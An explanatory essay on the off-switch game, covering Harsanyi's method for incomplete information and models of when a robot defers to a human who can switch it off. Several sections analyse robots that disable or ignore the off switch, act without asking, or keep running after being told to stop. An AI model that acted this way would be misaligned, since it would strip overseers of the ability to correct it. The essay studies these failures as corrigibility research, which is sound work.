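# Human oversight of AI as a non-cooperative game with incomplete information

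## How game theory handles players who do not know each other's goals

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of human oversight of AI. In it, a robot does not know whether the human it works for would want it to take a certain action. It can go ahead, ask her, or switch itself off. "Robot" here means any AI system with these three options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game in 2016. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) rebuilt it in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, using a method that the economist John Harsanyi devised in the 1960s for players who are unsure of one another's goals. The method is not specific to robots, so an example with two rival bakers can show how it works.

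### Players, payoffs and trees

In game theory, a game is any situation in which one person's result also depends on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) lists the minimum needed to describe a game mathematically: the players, the options open to each, and a utility function for each player, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that player likes better. These numbers, called payoffs, need not measure money or reflect selfish aims (a parent's payoff may rise with her child's happiness). When chance affects the outcome, a player compares moves by their expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

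If the players move one after another, a game tree shows the order. The tree starts from a single point. Each branching point marks one player's turn, each branch is a possible move, and the payoffs are at the ends. By convention, chance events are moves by a fictitious player called Nature, who has no payoffs and moves with fixed probabilities.

A player does not always know which point of the tree the game has reached. For example, a poker player who must bet cannot tell the point where her rival holds two aces from the point where he holds nothing. Game theorists group such points into an information set, which they usually draw as a dashed line around the points. The player must make the same move at every point in the set because she cannot tell them apart. In chess, both players see everything, so each information set contains one point.

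A player's strategy specifies a move for each of her information sets, including those she expects never to reach. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own.

### Harsanyi's problem

John Nash's work of the early 1950s dealt with players who know each other's preferences, according to Econlib's biography of Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, illustrated the difficulty of dropping that assumption with two players who each know only their own payoffs. Player 1's best move depends on what she believes about player 2's payoffs. It also depends on what she thinks he believes about hers, since that belief will shape his move, and on what she thinks he thinks she believes about his. Each further level is a probability distribution over the distributions one level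 down, and the levels never end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress up to then.

Harsanyi avoided the regress by replacing the original game with a strategically equivalent one. This method, now known as the Harsanyi transformation, first turns every kind of ignorance about the rules into ignorance about payoffs. For example, a player who does not know whether her rival has a certain move can treat it as available and be unsure whether its payoff to him is so low that he would never use it.

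A player's *type* describes everything she knows that the others do not, including her payoffs and her beliefs about the other players. Harsanyi illustrated this with a price war between two firms. For each firm, one chance event determines its costs and finances, and another determines how much it learns about its competitor. The firm's type consists of the outcomes of these two events.

Nature then draws the types at the start of the game, and each player sees only her own. All players know the probabilities with which Nature draws. This shared starting point is the common prior, and it does most of the work. A player who has learned her own type uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how likely each type of the other player now is:

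P(his type, given mine) = P(his type and mine together) ÷ P(my type)

An invented example shows how this avoids the regress. Each of two firms has either low or high costs. Nature makes both low with probability 0.4, both high with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases occur with probability 0.1. A low-cost firm concludes that its rival has low costs with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, while a high-cost firm puts that probability at 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. These beliefs determine the second level. A low-cost firm assigns probability 0.8 to facing a rival who is 80% sure that the first firm has low costs, and probability 0.2 to facing one who is only 20% sure. Each higher level follows from the one below it in the same way, so only the four probabilities in the prior need to be specified.

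How much does the construction assume? That the old game and the new one are equivalent is a postulate in Harsanyi's paper. It rests on the idea that a rational player uses her personal probabilities exactly as she would use known odds of the same size. It also needs the players' beliefs to fit together: there must be one distribution from which everybody's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule. Harsanyi called games that meet this condition consistent, and *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* distinguishes them from inconsistent games, for which no such distribution exists. (Whether players with a common prior can still disagree is a separate matter, and an important one when a robot and a human differ about what is good for her.)

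Nature's lottery is also a fiction. Taken literally, it implies that a firm exists for a moment before it learns its own costs, which Harsanyi admitted is unrealistic. He also described Reinhard Selten's alternative, in which every possible type is a separate player who chooses a strategy, and a lottery then picks which of them take part. Selten's version works even for inconsistent beliefs, but it adds many players who do not exist.

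### Two bakers

A newcomer is deciding whether to open a bakery in a village that already has one. If he does, the existing bakery's owner can start a price war or share the market. She may be *tough*, with costs low enough that she prefers a price war, or *soft*, with high costs. She knows which type she is, but the newcomer knows only that 30% of such owners are tough and 70% are soft. She knows that he believes this. The payoffs are as follows.

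| Outcome | Newcomer | Owner, if tough | Owner, if soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays away | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| He opens, she starts a price war | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| He opens, she shares the trade | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The tree begins with Nature's move, which makes the owner tough (probability 0.3) or soft (0.7). Each branch leads to a point where the newcomer chooses between opening and staying away. He has not seen Nature's move, so these two points form one information set, and he cannot plan to open against a soft owner and stay away from a tough one. Staying away ends the game. If he opens, the owner chooses between war and sharing. She has two such decision points, one for each type, and each is its own information set because she knows her costs and can see the new shop.

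The game can be solved by backward induction, which finds the best choices at the last turns, takes them as given, and then works back to the earlier turns. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define the method for games in which every player sees every move. Here the newcomer must also average over the points he cannot tell apart. A tough owner will fight, since he gets 3 from fighting and 2 from sharing. A soft owner will share, since he gets 2 from sharing and 0 from fighting. Opening is therefore worth 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 to the newcomer, against 0 for staying away, so he should open. If the share of tough owners rose above 3/7, or about 43%, he should stay away.

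If he could learn the owner's type first, he would open only against soft owners and expect a payoff of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Without that information he expects 0.9, so it is worth 1.2 to him.

The example also shows the difference between incomplete and imperfect information. Information is *incomplete* when a player does not know the rules of the game, such as another player's payoffs. It is *imperfect* when she knows the rules but has not seen every earlier move, including moves by chance. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because everyone knows the rules but nobody sees the other players' hands. Before we added Nature to the game, the newcomer had incomplete information because he did not know the owner's payoff from a price war. In the tree, he knows every payoff and the odds of every branch, and lacks only the result of Nature's draw, which is an earlier move. He is as ignorant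 as before, but his information is now imperfect rather than incomplete, and game theory already had methods for analyzing games with imperfect information.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

In a game with types, a strategy specifies what each type of a player would do. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of such strategies in which every type of every player maximises her expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and her beliefs about their types. Battigalli (2023), in *Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes these equilibria as the Nash equilibria of the game in which players choose their whole plans at the outset, and adds that some may be "imperfect".

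The bakers' game shows the problem with imperfect equilibria. Suppose the owner plans to start a price war if the newcomer opens, whatever her type, and the newcomer plans to stay away. He cannot gain by switching, since opening would bring him −4, and she cannot gain either, since she collects 6 under any plan while he stays away. The two plans therefore form an equilibrium. Yet if the newcomer did open, a soft owner would get 0 from a war and 2 from sharing, so she would share. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Nash, Harsanyi and Selten shared, Karl-Göran Mäler called such threats empty and credited Selten with the equilibrium concepts that exclude them.

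Games played in sequence raise a further problem, because an early move can reveal a player's type. Suppose the owner can cut her prices in the winter, before the newcomer decides, at a cost of 1 if she is soft and 0.5 if she is tough. The newcomer sees whether she cuts, and he believes that tough owners always cut and soft ones do so half the time. After a cut, Bayes' rule raises his probability that she is tough from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), about 0.46. That is above 3/7, so he stays away. But then a soft owner gets 5 if she cuts and 2 if she doesn't, so all soft owners will cut. If they all do, a cut is no evidence of her type, the newcomer's probability stays at 0.3, and he opens after all. Because beliefs and strategies depend on each other, one has to solve for both together.

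A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and, for each information set, a belief that assigns a probability to every point in the set. Each player's strategy must be the best one from every information set onwards, including sets that play never reaches, given the belief there and the other players' strategies. This requirement rules out empty threats. The beliefs must follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) describes the concept as a refinement of Nash equilibrium that keeps strategies and beliefs consistent with each other.

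In the winter version of the bakers' game, one such equilibrium has tough owners always cutting and soft owners cutting with probability 4/7. A cut then raises the newcomer's probability that the owner is tough to 3/7, which leaves him indifferent between opening and staying out, and he opens with probability 3/4. A soft owner therefore expects 2 whether or not she cuts, while a tough owner expects 3.25 if she cuts and 3 if she doesn't.

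In another equilibrium, no owner ever cuts prices, and the newcomer opens regardless because a cut would not change his beliefs about the owner. Bayes' rule cannot determine what he should believe after a cut, since the strategies give a cut zero probability and the formula would divide by zero. Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ over which beliefs are acceptable in such cases. Konicki and colleagues use a version that Bonanno proposed in 2011, which takes its notion of consistency from the theory of belief revision.

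Both equilibrium concepts assume that every player chooses rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players in a Bayesian game do not consider that an opponent might choose irrationally, although this is a convention among Harsanyi's successors and his formalism does not require it. Under this convention, a modeler who wants to represent a person who makes mistakes must invent a type for whom the mistake is the best move, as Wängberg and colleagues did for the human in the off-switch game.

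### Two meanings of "non-cooperative"

Non-cooperative game theory covers situations where, in Mäler's words, "the parties cannot make binding agreements". In standard usage, the term has nothing to do with hostility. According to the Princetoniana Museum's account of his prize, Nash distinguished these games from cooperative ones, in which the players can sign a contract that somebody will enforce. In a non-cooperative game, each player can only choose her own moves.

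Players with identical interests can therefore be in a non-cooperative game. The first example in the Stanford entry, which is about non-cooperative game theory, is a game in which Ann and Bob each pick one of two options. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. They always receive the same payoff, but they have no contract and may fail to match.

AI researchers often use "cooperative" for games like Ann and Bob's, in which the players' payoffs coincide, though "shared-payoff game" is a less ambiguous name. Wängberg and colleagues use "cooperative" in roughly this way when they say that the 2016 paper modelled the off-switch game as cooperative and that they see it as non-cooperative. They see it that way because the robot and the human may have different ideas about what is good for her, which has nothing to do with contracts. In Nash's sense both versions of the game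 are non-cooperative, since neither lets the robot or the human make a binding commitment. In calling the game non-cooperative, Wängberg and colleagues are claiming that the players are in conflict, which is debatable because the robot's purpose in their 2017 paper is still to maximise the human's payoff.

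## The off-switch game when robot and human share one payoff

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a robot would leave a human able to switch it off. Whatever its fixed goal, a machine usually has a reason to keep running, because it achieves nothing once it is off. Soares and others (2015) tried to remove that reason by adjusting the machine's utility function, but at best this left the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the 2016 game, the robot instead has the same payoff as the human but does not know what that payoff is.

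### The moves and the payoffs

The robot moves first and is considering one possible action. It can act, which covers anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the switch. It can ask, which means proposing the action to her and waiting for her reply. Or it can switch itself off. The human has a choice only if the robot asks, and she can then either let it take the action or switch it off. The action is worth U_a to her, and any outcome in which the robot is off is worth 0.

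| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Ask | 0 | U_a |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the payoff to both players. In Harsanyi's terms, U_a is the human's type, and the robot's initial belief about it is the common prior. The human's type can depend on facts about the world as well as on her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly might need an off switch, because she may know something that the robot does not.

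Suppose a care robot proposes to clear out a person's fridge. If the food has gone off, clearing it out is worth +10 to her. If the robot would be throwing away things she needs, such as her insulin, it is worth −20. The robot assigns these cases probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so acting has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, while switching off is worth 0. A robot that could not ask her would therefore clear out the fridge, despite a 30% chance of doing her serious harm.

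Now let it ask, and suppose that she is rational, meaning that she says yes if the action is good for her and no if it is bad. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The incentive to ask, written Δ, is the difference between this and the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[value of asking] − max{E[U_a], 0}

In the fridge example, Δ = 7 − 1 = 6.

### Why asking a rational human never loses

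The same holds for any belief the robot might have. Suppose U_a has the value u. Acting yields u and switching off yields 0. Asking yields the larger of the two, because she approves the action if u is positive and stops it if u is negative. Asking is therefore at least as good as either alternative for every u, so its average payoff is also at least as high, and Δ cannot be negative.

Δ is the smaller of asking's advantage over acting and its advantage over switching off. The first is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss if it is, because the human would stop a harmful action. The second is the probability that the action is good times the average gain if it is. In the fridge example, these are 0.3 × 20 = 6 and 0.7 × 10 = 7, so Δ is 6. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both advantages are above zero, so Δ is strictly positive and asking is the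 only best move.

A very confident robot still has an incentive to ask, but a weaker one. If it is 99% sure that the clear-out is good, it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 from asking, so Δ falls to 0.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) sketches I. J. Good's 1967 proof of that theorem. Whatever a person learns, she can then pick the option that is best given what she now knows. Given that knowledge, this option is at least as good as the one she would have picked without it. Since this is true for everything she might learn, it is also true on average. Learning the owner's type was worth 1.2 to the newcomer in the bakers' game, and learning whether the clear-out is good is worth 6 to the care robot. The robot learns from the human's yes or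 no only whether U_a is positive or negative, not how large it is, but that is all it needs to choose between acting and switching off.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the robot is certain the clear-out is worth +10, and that the human wrongly refuses 10% of the time. Asking is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting is worth 10, so Δ = −1. Given its beliefs, the robot does best for her by acting without giving her the chance to refuse.

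In general, if the robot knows that U_a = u and the human allows the action with probability π, the expected payoff from asking is πu.

- If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth u. So Δ = πu − u = −(1 − π)u.
- If u is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. So Δ = πu.

Both expressions are zero if she always decides correctly and negative if she sometimes errs, so a robot that is certain of her payoff never gains by asking, and it loses if she is at all unreliable. (The preprint of the 2016 paper pairs the two expressions with the wrong conditions, with a sign that makes Δ positive or zero for every human, but the paper's corollary, that asking is optimal under certainty only if she is rational, agrees with the version derived here.) *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models her errors as random noise in her judgement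 of the options, also finds that asking is never optimal for a robot without uncertainty.

The robot's uncertainty is not enough by itself either, because the human's answer has to depend on U_a. If she approved proposals with a fixed probability q, regardless of their merits, asking would be worth q × E[U_a]. This never exceeds the larger of E[U_a] and 0, so a switch that goes off at random has no value to the robot. If she decided about the fridge by tossing a coin, for example, asking would be worth 0.5 and acting would be worth 1.

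Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler would be a very poor judge of whether something had gone wrong. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. So a negative Δ is not always a design fault, because the robot is sometimes right not to ask.

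Most people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a toddler. To represent them, the 2016 paper uses a soft-max rule, under which the human is more likely to make a mistake when little depends on it. She allows the action with probability

π(U_a) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows without limit her answers approach coin tosses. The odds of a wrong answer against a right one are exp(−|U_a|/β), so they fall quickly as the stakes rise.

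If β is 4.55, for example, she wrongly refuses a good clear-out (+10) 10% of the time but wrongly approves a bad one (−20) about 1.2% of the time. With the robot's original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, asking her is worth about 6.2, and Δ is about 5.2. A robot that was 99% sure the clear-out was good would not ask the same person, because it would get about 8.9 from asking and 9.7 from acting.

The first robot keeps asking until β reaches about 95, at which point she approves good clear-outs 53% of the time and bad ones 45% of the time. It keeps asking even when her judgment is almost this poor because acting is worth only 1 more than switching off, and even slightly informative answers can make up that difference.

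### What the plots of Δ show

To study uncertainty and error together, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U_a is Gaussian. The mean μ is the robot's best estimate of what the action is worth, and the standard deviation σ measures how uncertain the robot is.

Their first plots assume a rational human. Δ is never negative, rises with σ, and approaches zero as σ does. It also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, because the robot is then surer whether acting or switching off is better. We can check this with the fridge example. The two-case belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 13.7. A bell curve with the same mean and spread gives a Δ of about 5, compared with 6 for the original belief. Δ falls to about 0.08 if we reduce σ to 1, or to about 0.45 if we instead keep σ at 13.7 and raise the mean to 20.

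For a human who errs, they derive a formula. It relies on a standard property of the bell curve: for a smooth function π, the average of U_a × π(U_a) equals μ times the average of π plus σ² times the average slope of π. That average is the value of asking. Subtracting the value of the better alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, leaves

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as it becomes slightly better for her. C is the event that she corrects the robot, either by stopping an action it would have taken or by allowing one it would have dropped.

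The second term is the payoff the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's approval responds to U_a. If her approval did not rise with U_a on average, the first term would be zero or negative, and the robot could not gain by asking. For a soft-max human, the average slope of π with respect to U_a is the average of π(1 − π), divided by β. The incentive to ask is therefore weaker when β is large or when the robot can predict the human's answer almost perfectly, for example because she nearly always says no.

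Three more plots, each for a different fixed mean, show how Δ varies with σ and β. Δ is lowest when the robot is nearly certain and the human makes many mistakes. In that region, the robot acts without asking if the mean is positive, as in the toddler example, and switches itself off if the mean is negative. If the mean is zero, the second term vanishes, and asking is optimal at every combination of σ and β in the plot.

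Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, but that too much makes it ineffective. In their version of the game, a designer builds a robot for customers with varying preferences, and the robot receives a noisy observation of each customer's U_a. The designer can program the robot to treat the observation as noisier than it is, which increases σ and strengthens the robot's incentive to ask. But the average value to customers peaks when the robot's uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes. Beyond that point, the value falls, and it falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it must also select which one to propose.

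The direction of these effects matters more than the exact curves, which depend on convenient assumptions. Wängberg and colleagues call the bell curve and the soft-max rule "typically not realistic". Their 2017 model drops both and instead represents mistakes with a hidden anti-rational type.

### Robots that do not value learning

Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that either assumption holds for every AI system we might build. Some theories of rational choice, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, allow an agent to give special weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent sometimes turns down free evidence because the evidence might be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer not to learn.

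Computer scientists have also shown that updating by Bayes' rule is intractable in general, even as an approximation, so a real system will at best come close to it. A system that accounts for this should assign some probability to updating wrongly, and any such probability makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

How much this weakens the original result depends on what happens after the human answers. In the 2016 game, her answer takes effect automatically. We saw that asking a rational human is at least as good as acting or switching off for each value of U_a, so even a robot that focuses on worst cases has no reason to avoid asking. The robot also doesn't need to update its beliefs, since it simply does as she says. The difficulty arises if the robot hears her answer and then decides for itself what to do. Neth makes much the same distinction in a footnote, noting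 that the two versions of the game are no longer equivalent once we allow for information aversion or misleading answers.

### Answers that may be misleading

Neth's other objection applies even if the robot satisfies all of Good's assumptions. He adapts an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, a robot personal assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If her answers are always correct, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

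Now suppose that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Rob may have misheard her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. The value of asking becomes

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Beyond that, Rob does better, by its own estimate, to book without asking.

The threshold is so low because Rob can still expect booking to be worthwhile after a mostly reliable no. Asking differs from booking only when Alice says no, so asking is better exactly when her no would convince Rob that booking is bad on average. At ε = 2%, a no reduces Rob's probability that she would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. But Rob expects her to gain 45 if she would like it and to lose only 5 if she would not, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. Rob therefore does better to book without asking, because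 if it asked, it would have to accept her no.

Deferring to someone can therefore be worth less than learning from her. At ε = 2%, hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely would be worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever she said. Deferring is worth about 39.7. Good's theorem guarantees that hearing her answer does no harm if Rob can still choose freely, but this guarantee doesn't extend to obeying her.

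The 1.2% figure depends heavily on the assumption that she is as likely to be wrong about a disastrous booking as about a trivial one. If her mistakes followed the soft-max rule instead, most of them would occur when she was nearly indifferent, and Rob would keep asking until she was wrong about 8% of the time overall. But there is no reason to expect lies or strategic answers to become rarer as the stakes rise. Neth also observes that for any error rate above zero, one can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

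It is arguably fine for Rob not to ask if its initial beliefs are reasonable, as with the toddler in the car. But designers turned to the off switch because they could not be sure of writing down people's preferences correctly, and Neth thinks that specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. He imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts that their answers would be accurate, it will go ahead without asking them. Once the human can err, then, whether the robot asks depends on its prior, and this seems to be the most serious problem for the original result. With a perfectly rational human, the robot asks however mistaken its prior is, provided that the prior does not rule out either a good or a bad result.

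### Repeated games and costly questions

Two more assumptions of the 2016 game are that it lasts for one round and that questions are free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relax each of them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider class of games in which a human and a robot share a payoff function that only the human knows. A corrigible robot is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

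In the repeated game, the robot can propose action a, propose action b, or do nothing each round. The human can tell it to switch off but cannot force it to. Suppose there are 100 rounds, a is worth −1 to her and b is worth +1. The robot starts by proposing a, and she tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would comply, because it has learned that a is not good for her. But b might be valuable in the 99 remaining rounds, so the robot does better to ignore the instruction, wait, and propose b in the next round. Freedman and Gleave fix this problem by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still tells the robot to switch off when she could have said "wait", it can infer that she has no use for b either.

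Questions also take up the human's time and attention, and the robot has to wait while she thinks. If a question lowers the shared payoff by c in the one-round game, asking has a net advantage of Δ − c, so the robot should ask only if Δ exceeds c. It would be worth interrupting the owner of the fridge if c is below 6. For the hotel, Δ is only 0.5 even if Alice never errs, so a small inconvenience would be enough to make Rob book without asking. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless.

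The robot also faces a trade-off between asking few questions and getting reliable answers. People find long plans hard to judge, so a robot that proposes a whole plan at once will get less reliable answers and have more reason to disregard them. It could split the plan into small steps that are easier to judge, but then it would have to ask more questions. Small steps are not always easy to judge either. One reader of the post replied that a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they were approving.

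Freedman and Gleave find their robots' failures somewhat reassuring, because the robots that disobey typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that the human has just rejected. This reassurance does not apply to Neth's robot, which never asks the human.

Finally, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U_a in the 2016 game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as dependent on where the robot can get its information, as well as on how well calibrated the robot is. If the care robot could find out for itself, without losing any payoff, whether the clear-out would be good for the fridge's owner, it would expect 7 without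 asking her. Asking a rational owner is also worth 7, so Δ would be 0. If she gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the clear-out was good or bad for her, asking would be worth only 5.7, and the robot would do better to check the fridge itself and decide without her.

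## Treating human error as a hidden type

In the 2016 game, the response of a human who makes mistakes is a chance event rather than a choice. A formula, such as the soft-max rule, converts the action's value, U_a, into the probability that she allows it. Wängberg and colleagues object that this makes the 2016 analysis "not fully game theoretic", because game theory assumes as an axiom that players are rational. They wanted a version in which the robot and the human both maximise a payoff, whatever mistakes she tends to make.

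The axiom is looser than this suggests, because game theorists also study players who make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced, players choose better moves more often than worse ones and rarely make errors that would greatly reduce their payoff. The soft-max human fits that description well, so Wängberg and colleagues could have kept her and used a different kind of equilibrium. Instead, they changed the human and kept the usual equilibrium. One clear advantage of this choice is that they need no rule about which errors are rare.

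### Turning a mistake into a choice

Wängberg and colleagues call a human *p-rational* if she picks the better of her options with probability p. Here r denotes that probability, because p denotes the robot's probability that its action is good.

At r = 1 she is the rational human of the 2016 game, at r = 1/2 her decisions are no better than a coin toss, and below 1/2 she is wrong more often than right. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots. It describes the human at r = 0 as "rational, but misaligned" and uses "completely irrational" only for r = 1/2. These labels make sense because someone who is always wrong must track the facts as closely as someone who is always right. If the care robot could do the opposite of what she said, she would be as useful to it as a perfect judge. In the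 off-switch game it has to obey her, so at r = 0 asking her about the fridge is worth 0.3 × (−20) = −6.

Proposition 4 of the 2017 paper applies when a human chooses between two options, such as allowing an action and switching the robot off. It states that an r-rational human with utility function u behaves like a player who is always rational but whose utility function is u with probability r and −u with probability 1 − r.

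The proof is short:

- With probability r, the human picks the option with the higher u, as a player who maximises u would.
- With probability 1 − r, she picks the other option. As there are only two, this is the one with the lowest u. Reversing the sign of every utility turns the lowest into the highest, so a player who maximises −u would pick it too.

Each option therefore has the same probability in both descriptions. (If the two options are equally good, neither choice is a mistake and there is nothing to prove.)

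The *anti-rational type* is the player who maximises −u. Suppose that clearing out the fridge is worth +10 to its owner and that she wrongly refuses 10% of the time. In the new description, Nature gives her a payoff for the clear-out of +10 with probability 0.9, in which case she allows it, and −10 with probability 0.1, in which case she refuses. Nobody who saw only her answer could tell the two descriptions apart.

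The value of r can vary with the action. The soft-max human with β = 4.55 judges a good clear-out correctly 90% of the time and a bad one correctly 98.8% of the time. Nature reproduces these errors by drawing the anti-rational type with probability 10% when the clear-out is good and 1.2% when it is bad. The same method can reproduce any other pattern of errors between two options.

### Nature moves twice

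The rebuilt game has four steps:

1. Nature picks U_a, the value of the action to the human.
2. Nature picks the human's type, rational or anti-rational, with odds that may depend on U_a.
3. The robot, which has seen neither of Nature's moves, acts, asks or switches itself off.
4. If the robot asks, the human, who knows U_a and her own type, allows the action or switches the robot off.

The robot does not know what the action is worth to the human or whether she will answer correctly. Wängberg and colleagues apply the Harsanyi transformation to each unknown, so Nature chooses U_a to represent the first and the human's type to represent the second.

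The full tree has a branch for every possible value of U_a. Wängberg and colleagues merge the branches where U_a has the same sign, counting zero as positive, which leaves four. For the fridge, suppose the clear-out is good with probability 0.7, and the owner is right 90% of the time whether it is good or bad. The probability of a good clear-out and a rational owner is then 0.63, and the probability of a good clear-out and an anti-rational owner is 0.07. For a bad clear-out, the corresponding probabilities are 0.27 and 0.03. The robot has a decision point on each branch, and all four belong to one information set.

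### The four tables

Each branch has its own payoff table. In each cell, the robot's payoff comes first and the human type's second. Wängberg and colleagues set the size of every gain and loss to 1. The columns show what the human would do if the robot asked, and bold cells are Nash equilibria.

| Good action, rational human | She would switch it off | She would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | **1, 1** | **1, 1** |
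| Ask | 0, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Switch off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

| Good action, anti-rational human | She would switch it off | She would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | **1, −1** | **1, −1** |
| Ask | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Switch off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

| Bad action, rational human | She would switch it off | She would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Ask | **0, 0** | −1, −1 |
| Switch off | **0, 0** | **0, 0** |

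| Bad action, anti-rational human | She would switch it off | She would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Ask | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Switch off | **0, 0** | **0, 0** |

The robot's payoff is U_a whenever the action goes ahead, whichever type of human it faces. A rational human also gets U_a, so the two payoffs are equal in every cell and the players' interests don't conflict. An anti-rational human gets −U_a, so games with this type are zero-sum, with the two payoffs adding up to zero in every cell.

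When the action is good and the human is anti-rational, she would get −1 from allowing it and 0 from stopping it, so she would stop it if the robot asked. The robot would therefore get 0 from asking and 1 from acting, so it acts. Both cells in the top row are equilibria because her plan does not affect the payoffs once the robot has acted.

Some of the bold cells depend on plans that the human would not carry out, like the soft baker's threat of a price war. For example, if the action is bad and the human is rational, there is an equilibrium in which the robot switches itself off and she plans to allow the action if asked. If the robot did ask, she would stop the action. Once we require her to choose well at her own turn, each type has a single plan. The rational human allows good actions and stops bad ones, and the anti-rational human does the reverse.

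Asking is useful only because the robot does not know which table applies. In each table, some other move does at least as well. If the action is good, acting gets the robot 1, and asking can get it no more than that. If the action is bad, switching off gets it 0, which is also the most it can get by asking.

### One move for all four tables

The four tables that Wängberg and colleagues call subgames are not subgames in the standard sense. According to Columbia University's *Lecture 7*, a subgame must start at a point that is alone in its information set and include everything that follows. The robot's four decision points share an information set, so no subgame can start at any of them. Apart from the whole game, the only subgames start at the human's turns, because she knows everything that has happened by then.

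The difference matters because players in a true subgame can ignore the rest of the tree. If the robot could do that, it would act whenever the action was good, switch itself off whenever it was bad, and never need to ask. But it has to choose one move for all four tables, just as the newcomer in the bakers' game could not open a shop only against soft owners. Wängberg and colleagues' calculations are correct, because they average the payoff of each move over the four tables, using the robot's probabilities. For the fridge, asking is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.03 × (−20) = 5.7, which matches the 2016 formula for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time.

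Wängberg and colleagues set every gain and loss to 1, arguing that multiplying payoffs by a positive number never affects strategic play. This is true for the human, who knows which table she is in. But the robot has to compare gains in one table with losses in another, so for the robot it is true only if we multiply all the tables by the same number. With payoffs of 1 and −1 and a 70% chance that the clear-out is good, acting is worth 0.4 and beats switching off. If a good clear-out is worth +10 and a bad one −30, acting is worth 7 − 9 = −2 and switching off is better. We can therefore predict the human's choice from the tables, but the robot's choice also depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which Wängberg and colleagues put back when they calculate expected values.

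Although the human is now formally a rational player, the robot still faces a decision under uncertainty, because the human does not try to anticipate what it will do. The human moves last, and each type has one best reply, whatever the robot believes or intends. The robot therefore needs only the probability of each reply, as in the 2016 model. For the same error rates, the two models give the same value of asking.

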